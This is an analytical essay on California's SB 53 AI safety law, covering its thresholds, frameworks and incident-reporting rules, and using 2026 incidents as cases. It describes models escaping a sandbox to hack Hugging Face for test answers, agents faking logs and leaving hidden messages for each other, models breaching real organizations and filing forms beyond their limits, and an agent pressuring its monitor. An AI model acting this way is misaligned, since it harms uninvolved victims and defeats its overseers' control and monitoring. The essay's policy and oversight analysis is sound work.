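It is hard to tell from a single version of a framework whether a company is becoming less careful. If one version calls for stronger security when a model succeeds in 20 percent of simulated attacks, and the next raises the figure to 40 percent, a reader who has kept both can see the change and read the company's reason for it. The reader can just as easily see when a promise has become a statement of intent. SB 53 requires a justification only for material changes, so a company might make a long series of small edits without having to justify them. This is a good reason to compare the newest version with the oldest as well as with the previous one.

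Test results can also form a series, and the reports may come often. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that relays Fortune's reporting. An annual report would have covered all three releases at once.

However, SB 53 requires only summaries, and the tests behind them may change from one model to the next, which would keep something like a CUSUM chart from working. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this problem when it reviewed a policy blueprint from OpenAI. In its view, comparable transparency reports and other requirements rely on methods and materials that do not yet exist, including measures for loss of control.

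Other changes might never appear in these documents. Hospitals and banks could come to depend heavily on AI agents without any developer having to report it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as harm from a single incident, so a developer doesn't have to assess smaller harms that add up. A company's staff can also apply its framework less strictly without changing the text.

### Anthropic's move from pausing to reporting

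Anthropic publicly changed a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that predates SB 53. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, the company moved away from a promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and it now relies more on its periodic Risk Reports.

This is an improvement for noticing a danger that builds up gradually. A Risk Report is due even if Anthropic has released nothing and no model has reached a threshold. It covers the overall risk from the company's models, so several moderate changes can appear in the same assessment. Ambiguous test results, which caused problems under the old policy, don't delay the report. GovAI's argument for honesty about constraints also supports the new version.

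A promise to pause, however weak, made clear in advance what should follow from a bad result, whereas Anthropic can publish an alarming finding in a Risk Report and remain free to carry on. Anthropic also writes the reports itself and has a commercial interest in what they conclude. These are reasons to agree with the critics who complained of abandoned commitments. Competitors may also follow Anthropic's example, as GovAI feared.

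SB 53 would not have prevented any of this. The law holds a company to a promise to pause only if the promise appears in the framework the law requires, and the company can remove it by publishing the new version and a reason. The public would learn of the removal, possibly after the company had acted on it. I think the Risk Reports make a gradual danger easier to see but do less to stop Anthropic if it sees one.

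### Is anyone complying?

"It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a hearing on August 10, 2026, a little over seven months after the law took effect, Mission Local reports. She is responsible for overseeing the law and chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which was discussing the Hugging Face attack. Her remark was not a finding that any company had broken the law. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework, but checking whether staff follow it requires information from inside the company.

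In September the Midas Project complained more specifically that OpenAI had published no risk levels under its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The framework, which OpenAI published in May, covers four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Capital reports that OpenAI was supposed to give each new model a level from one to three for each kind of risk, and that the levels determine which safeguards apply.

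OpenAI rejected the complaint. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explained how those practices met regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no separate rating for loss of control. The Astra system card discussed whether people can control the model and described real-time monitoring for misaligned behavior, but without a rating, readers could not tell whether these were the safeguards OpenAI had promised.

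OpenAI may have assigned the missing risk levels without publishing them. But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the assessments it carries out under its framework and their results, and a risk level looks very much like a result. At least for loss of control, this complaint seems stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it depends less on how one ambiguous sentence is read. OpenAI's reply also shows that when a company has two frameworks, outsiders can be unsure which one it is following.

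Few people have measured the quality of the frameworks. One 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices in the twelve documents would have scored 52 percent. The scores are for documents written before SB 53 took effect, and a low score does not show that a company failed to follow its framework.

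California's most forceful action so far appears to rest on other laws. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, and CBS News reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law.

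OpenAI's published promises are also at issue in this case. Bonta calls the company's assurances about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers risky, which could cost it far more than $1 million. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about its efforts to understand the problem.

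The state had not learned everything it wanted to know from what was published. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office said the full scope of such attacks was unclear because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

### Will disclosure become a formality?

A company could meet much of what SB 53 requires with long documents that commit it to little and hardly anyone reads. It could update them every year, give a plausible reason for each change and summarize tests that nobody can compare. The low scores and the disputes over OpenAI's wording make this a reasonable worry.

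Illinois's SB 315 requires independent verification that companies keep their safety commitments, whereas California and New York rely on the companies' own reports, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Independent verification should make it harder for a company to publish a good safety framework and then ignore it. It does less about a weak framework, because an auditor may have to conclude that the company kept a vague promise.

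Regulators can address vagueness in frameworks by requiring more detail. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California makes as it puts SB 53 into practice, and argue that such early choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. More detail would give the Attorney General firmer commitments to enforce, so companies would probably resist it. Rules about detail can also make documents longer without making them clearer.

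Outsiders can use even a poor framework to ask a developer useful questions. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin and Johnston argued that at least one of the models involved seemed to have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the framework prescribed safeguards at that level before development could continue, and he asked whether OpenAI planned to have them. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra critical. Their question may not have influenced the company, but they could not have asked it so precisely if the framework had been secret.

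Another reply, a political one, is that legislators can add to a disclosure law after it passes. CSIS observes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed the stronger SB 1047, asked California in August to add rules to SB 53.

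## Which thresholds remain inside the reporting laws?

SB 53 has no response trigger, since no official has to act on anything a developer publishes or reports. But most other parts of the California law contain fixed tests. These tests determine which companies the law covers, which harms those companies must consider, when a report on a model is due and which accidents they must report to the state. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a state official said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report.

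### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations.

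The heavier duties depend on revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not be large until 2028, however capable its models were. Until then it would still have to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the Attorney General could not seek SB 53's civil penalty if it failed to do so.

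Neither test measures danger directly. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, points out that developers may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm as training becomes more efficient. The EU's AI Act sets a default threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of users.

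The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue test, arguing that the law should depend on a model's risk and not its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that has built influential models. Anthropic, which supported the bill, replied in effect that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The Assembly's floor analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), prints both letters. Both sides may be right. Few small companies will build a dangerous model, but if one does, SB 53 will require less of it than of a large company with a harmless model.

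Governor Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. The law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold as that bill.

### Which harms count

"Catastrophic risk" is the most important definition in SB 53, because the safety frameworks, the risk assessments and part of the incident reporting all depend on it. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

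- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information already available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property, but other intangible losses can.

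The words "single incident" exclude much of the harm that builds up gradually. Suppose that autonomous agents stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year. The total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each theft would be far below it. The law does not define "single incident", so a prosecutor might argue that one coordinated campaign was a single incident. That argument would be much harder to make if the agents worked for different criminals and came from several developers. Harm that involved no crime, weapon or loss of control would not count, however large it was.

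### When a report on a model is due

A developer owes a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Each large developer's framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the company helps to set this threshold. It could improve a model every month for a year, never by enough to meet its own test, and owe no new report, even though the total change might be greater than the difference between two models with different names.

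The law has a partial remedy for this. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This standing duty covers models the public has never seen, but developers only have to summarize the assessments they have made. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that a company may skip assessments, or do them less rigorously, if only an assessment creates a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for one. SB 53 limits the problem somewhat by making large developers follow their own frameworks, which must describe how they assess these risks.

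Legislators also knew that developers would define the capability thresholds in those frameworks. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, whose committee handled the bill, told colleagues that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

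Every frontier developer, large or small, must tell Cal OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 recognizes four kinds:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them or theft of them, if someone dies or is physically injured as a result;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or physically injures someone;
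4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena.

One injured person is enough for the first and third kinds, but the harm must be physical and must already have happened. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the first kind until somebody was hurt. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to civilization, called such a theft a "huge, huge red flag" in San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York's bill at the time would have required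 reports of incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the state later adopted California's narrower wording.

Only the fourth kind of incident can give the state a warning before anyone is harmed, and it applies only if the developer concludes that several conditions are met. Some descriptions of the law omit it. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

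### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test answers. The committee's background paper cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

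What happened partly fits the second kind of incident. The models carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage fell far short of $1 billion. "Loss of control", in the third kind, also seems a fair description, but Arnold and Llerena found no physical injury. The lack of injury also rules out the first kind, whatever happened to the weights.

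That leaves deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since the models tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the models might also have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. More evidence emerged in late August. Mission Local reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks much more like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring than cheating on a test does.

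SB 53's exception for evaluations is narrower than some reports suggested. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. But the exception applies only to the fourth kind of reportable incident, so a developer would have to report a fatal loss of control even if it happened during a test. The evaluation must also be "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, whereas OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. OpenAI might argue that a model in a hacking test is invited to defeat any defenses it meets, including the company's own. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the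 exception, because nothing they knew about the test suggested that it was meant to include an attack on a real company.

The last condition, that the episode demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that most capability improvements make a model's actions potentially more serious. They also consider the breach, which did limited damage, far less serious than an event that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property.

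Whether the breach must be reported depends largely on what "increased" means. If the episode itself must have made a catastrophe more likely, the breach probably doesn't qualify, because it ended and OpenAI could tighten its controls. The case for reporting is stronger if the episode only has to show that the risk was greater than people had thought. The models had attacked an uninvolved company without instructions, and a sufficiently damaging attack of that kind is one of the catastrophes in the law. The word "demonstrates" seems to favor this second reading. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to inform the authorities promptly about emerging risks. Even under a liberal reading, though, the increase in risk must be material.

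At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His claim is well supported for the three kinds of incident that require actual harm. For the fourth, the law's wording better supports Arnold and Llerena's conclusion that the answer is unclear. Snow spoke before METR published its findings about the faked logs, which strengthen the case for deception but don't settle the question of risk.

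This uncertainty shows that the reporting duty in SB 53 is circular. A report must explain why the incident qualifies, so the developer has to reach a conclusion about deception and catastrophic risk before it owes the state anything. Arnold and Llerena object that an incident report is supposed to produce the information needed to reach such a conclusion. The developer is also the first to judge whether it must report, and it usually has the most information.

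In this case the answer made little difference to what the public learned. If OpenAI had discovered a critical safety incident on July 21, it would have had until August 5 to send Cal OES the incident's date, a short description, its reasons for reporting and whether internal use was involved. OpenAI had already published much of that, and the state could not have released the report under its public records law. A duty to report matters more when a company would prefer to say nothing. KQED noted that no one in Sacramento or Washington could say how often that had happened.

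### Why the definitions are narrow

Legislators had reasons for setting a high bar. In SB 53's opening findings, they state that they intend to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The business groups complained that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days and could face a $1 million penalty for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation.

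The state has limited time too. Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report that developers file. Legislative staff estimated that its work under the law might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, depending mostly on staffing. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

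Developers could end up filing too many reports. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If every such trick required a separate report, a developer running thousands of tests could file so many that an important one was overlooked.

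But hardly anyone had proposed the kind of rule the spokesperson rejected. A rule could cover a frontier model's unauthorized attack on an outside company without covering every stolen password at an AI firm. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the more burdensome a reporting duty is, the fewer events it should cover. A law could ask for brief reports on a wide range of events and more onerous disclosures only for narrowly defined ones. A developer could send a simple notice during an emergency and a fuller account afterwards, and it could combine less serious events in periodic reports.

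This addresses the complaint about paperwork better than the one about penalties, because a company that must report more kinds of events has more chances to miss one. The Legislature could set smaller fines for late or incomplete notices and keep the full penalty for deliberate concealment.

There was also a political reason not to set the threshold lower, since Newsom might have vetoed the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with Newsom to produce a meaningful bill "that he would sign".

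### How the thresholds changed during passage

Most of the narrowing came in amendments dated September 5, 2025, less than a month before Newsom signed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes and said they addressed opponents' concerns. It also noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

| | Earlier versions of SB 53 | Law as signed |
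|---|---|---|
| Revenue of a "large" developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| People harmed in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Critical safety incidents | Some kinds did not need actual harm | Three of the four kinds need it |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
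| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | Not required |
| Assessments of internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for Cal OES |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The casualty threshold fell while others rose. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as 100 deaths, and the final law sets it at 50 deaths or serious injuries. Developers mostly have to assess this harm as a future possibility, so the lower figure slightly broadens their assessments. It adds little to incident reporting, because an accident that seriously injured 51 people would be in the news long before a 15-day reporting deadline.

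The loss of rulemaking power may matter more than any of the numerical thresholds. The earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. One version of SB 1047 would similarly have let a state body revise its definition of a covered model from 2027, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final SB 53 gives no agency this power. The Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the Legislature can make those changes, by passing a new law.

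The department has to consider whether a company could tell in advance that a definition covered it, how simple the test would be, and whether outsiders could check the result. These are sensible criteria for a coverage threshold, but the review doesn't extend to the terms "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" or "deploy". If the department concluded that the July breach should have been reportable, the review clause wouldn't require it to say so.

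Cal OES can do even less about the definitions. It may make regulations only to recognize federal reporting rules at least as strict as California's, and it must withdraw that recognition if the federal rules no longer qualify. Snow said that the breach did not meet the threshold, which his agency had no authority to lower. SB 53 has a procedure for updating who it covers but no similar one for updating what they must report, although Newsom's office defended the law as designed to be updated.

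Fixed definitions let companies plan and prevent an agency from expanding its own authority whenever an incident makes headlines. Legislators, whom voters can remove, have to approve each change. The drawback is delay, which grows more serious as models change faster than legislatures meet. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it had been "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the bill passed. The Legislature had therefore written its rules for more serious events than it had yet seen, without allowing anyone to adjust the rules when unexpected events occurred.

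### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it had "multiple state pathways", as he told Mission Local. The Assembly committee's description of the bill makes this plausible. The bill's safety duties began before a developer trained a model, so they did not depend on a release. Besides the kill switch and outside audits, the bill would have required cybersecurity safeguards and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, and let the Attorney General request a developer's unredacted records.

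SB 1047 would also have allowed penalties when a model caused property damage, theft or misappropriation. KQED reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials. A first penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, that would be $50 million, or 50 times SB 53's maximum.

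Wiener's claim is about coverage, which would not necessarily have prevented the breach. OpenAI tried to isolate its models, and its lawyers could have argued that those precautions were reasonable. Auditors might have found the weakness beforehand, or might have approved the arrangement. Nathan Calvin of Encode was more cautious, telling Mission Local that if SB 1047 had passed, the state could have "started to work around" things like mandatory audits. California may have lost two years of practice because of the veto, even if the bill as written would not have stopped this attack.

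### Changes since July

The laws California has passed since the breach mainly concern auditors. In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither requires a developer to report an incident like the July breach.

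At a hearing on SB 53 in October, Bauer-Kahan said that her colleagues would go further and put forward a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as they returned (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

The most detailed proposals came from Newsom's administration on November 18. They would widen incident reporting and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Only the wider scope would have mattered in July, because a shorter deadline has no effect on an event that nobody has to report. The shorter deadline also strengthens the complaint about missing facts. Arnold and Llerena recommend rapid reports for a small number of severe incidents and think many others, including ones like the breach, could have longer deadlines.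 A short notice within 48 hours, with details to follow, might satisfy both.

Another recommendation, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), is for the state to set baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow. Companies would then have less freedom to choose their own thresholds. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This disclosure is one of the better proposals for spotting gradual change, because the state could track increases in that figure without first deciding what level is dangerous.

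None of this is binding yet. On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has also promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

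### Which thresholds does a law need?

Every reporting law needs a coverage threshold, because companies must be able to tell whether the law applies to them. A computing threshold is a reasonable start if someone can revise it as training becomes more efficient. The revenue threshold is easier to justify for long annual documents than for a short notice about a serious accident. SB 53 already requires that notice from smaller frontier developers, so the Legislature could extend the penalty for withholding it to them, perhaps at a lower rate.

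A law also has to specify which harms developers should assess. Legislators could include the harm from a series of related incidents, or the total harm over a year, rather than only the harm from a single incident. This would cover some of the damage that accumulates gradually, but it would be harder to apply, since many small harms involve models from several companies and no developer could add them up alone.

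A large developer could report on all its models every three or six months, including those it uses only internally, instead of reporting mainly at deployment. It could add a shorter report when it released something new. Regular reports would catch a long series of small modifications, and Arnold and Llerena note that such reports also reduce the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch.

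Incident reporting needs an event threshold, but it doesn't need most of the conditions in SB 53. Arnold and Llerena would make the theft of a model or a loss of control reportable even if it harmed nobody. They would also include unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Some of these terms are also vague, and a company could claim that it had expected almost any event.

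Legislators could avoid much of the argument by basing reporting duties on facts that an engineer can establish quickly. A developer might have to report when its model enters another organization's systems without permission, when anyone copies model weights without authorization, or when a model falsifies the records used to monitor it. The July breach would have met the first condition, without anyone having to decide what the models intended or how much they had increased the risk of a catastrophe. The list would still miss new kinds of accident, but an agency with narrow rulemaking power could add them without gaining power to dictate safeguards. If legislators will not grant rulemaking power, they could at least add "critical safety incident" to the definitions that the Department of Technology reviews every year.

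## Can incident reports reveal a danger that is building up?

A long series of incident reports might show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, which a single accident rarely does. An official who read every report could notice that the same kind of safeguard kept failing at different companies, or that agents were exceeding their permissions more often than a year earlier. The reports would have to arrive in time to be useful and describe events in comparable terms. But in 2026 developers found many of the known incidents weeks or months after they happened, by searching old records.

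### The path of a report

An incident goes through six steps before people outside the company can learn from it. Someone detects it, traces it to a particular model (attribution) and decides whether it meets a legal definition (classification). The developer then files a report, an authority reviews the report, and the authority may share what it has learned.

Detection was the weakest step in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar,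 a member of Congress, asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

Victims have trouble telling which AI model was responsible for an incident because an agent's request doesn't include the model's name. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, filled in a tip form on the Philadelphia police website and falsely claimed to have seen someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. It left the name and contact fields blank, and the site flagged the tip as spam, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police learned that an AI had sent the tip only because Anthropic found the submission and told them.

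Whether an event counts as an incident depends on which definition the developer uses. During tests in 2026, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, and the applications would probably be near misses, because officials processed none of them. Federal guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the limits an operator has set, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the applications look a lot like one. They would probably not count under SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires physical injury or enormous damage.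 Adding up reports made under these three definitions would produce a meaningless total.

### What California asks for, and how soon

A California incident report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the law on Counsel Stack. A developer could meet these requirements in one paragraph. The law does not require the developer to include logs, name the people affected, explain the cause or describe a remedy. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but does not have to.

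The four items also leave out the date the developer discovered the incident. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so Cal OES cannot tell from these items alone whether a report is late. It also cannot calculate how long detection took, which would be one of the more useful things to track. The agency could ask for the discovery date on its form, because the law sets only the form's minimum contents.

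If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, and a new office called DIGIT will oversee the large developers, according to The Paypers. The EU's Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different harms, counted from when a developer learns that its model was involved:

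- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. Cal OES or the Attorney General may share these reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law has no provision for sharing them with other developers, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information. The annual report could reveal a rise in incidents, but a company might not learn in time that a competitor's tests had failed in the same way as its own.

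AI companies recognize that information needs to be shared faster than this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that managing the risks requires notifying the right people in time.

### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach in July led OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old test records, and several other cases then came to light. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions between July and October. By the executive's own tally, the true number is probably over 80.

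The table lists the main cases except Hugging Face. The delay is the time from the event to the first known notice to a victim, an official or the public. Where a source gives only the month, the delay is a range.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | First known notice | Who made it known | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | April onward | July 24 | July 27, to victims; public July 30 | Anthropic | 88–117 days for the earliest |
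| Anthropic model in a fourth breach | January | August | September 9, to the public | Anthropic | 221–251 days |
| Mythos 5 acts against real people in a UK government test | — | — | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | — |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | August | September 10, to the government | OpenAI | 84 days |
| Google's Gemini in a breach | May | — | About September | Google | About four months |
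| Meta agents take unauthorized actions | — | — | Between July and October | Meta | — |
| Anthropic model sends false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7, to the police | Anthropic, then the police | 81 days |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8, to officials | Anthropic, then the State Department | 130–160 days for the first |

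Sources disagree on the year of the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a partisan commentary, dates 19 of them to August 2025. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* gives dates between May and August 2026, citing the New York Times, and these fit Hoefer's account.

The British case is the only one in the table that an outside tester disclosed. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring it.

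Incidents usually took longer to discover than to disclose. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". If either law had applied, the nine days would have met California's reporting deadline but missed New York's. A reporting deadline could have cut at most nine days from the 81-day delay, while better monitoring could have cut most of it.

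In the Australian case both delays were substantial. OpenAI identified the breach in August during a review of 50 petabytes of data, and told the government on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that the company should have been much faster. He said OpenAI contacts an affected organization as soon as it is confident it has identified an incident, but he did not commit to a deadline. He also said some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know at once. If a reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes confident, a longer investigation gives it more time to report. Governments that want early warning should therefore count from when the company has a reasonable suspicion, and accept that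 some notices will be wrong.

### Did the series show a trend?

The cases shared a fault that would have been easy to dismiss in any one of them. Several models met an obstacle and found another way to finish the task. The visa model could not use its practice form, so it filled in the real one. On its own, an incomplete visa form looks like a clerical mistake. In the first group of breaches, a model that had trouble reaching a fictional company attacked a real one with the same name. Search Engine Journal reports that another model got an error from a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands.

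The false murder tip fits less well. The model's instructions told it not to log in or share personal information, but did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the lesser cases, including the tip and other unwanted form submissions, had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the breaches.

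Anthropic also changed its diagnosis after looking more closely at the cases. In July, it considered its three breaches closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. In September, it wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An authority that closed the case after the July account would have recorded the wrong cause, which is a good reason to require follow-up reports.

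It is much harder to tell whether the danger was growing. The disclosures clustered after July because companies had started looking, so not much can be inferred from them about how often such incidents happened in 2025. Some newer models also behaved better in a simulation of one breach. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about how far a simulation could predict behavior on the real internet.

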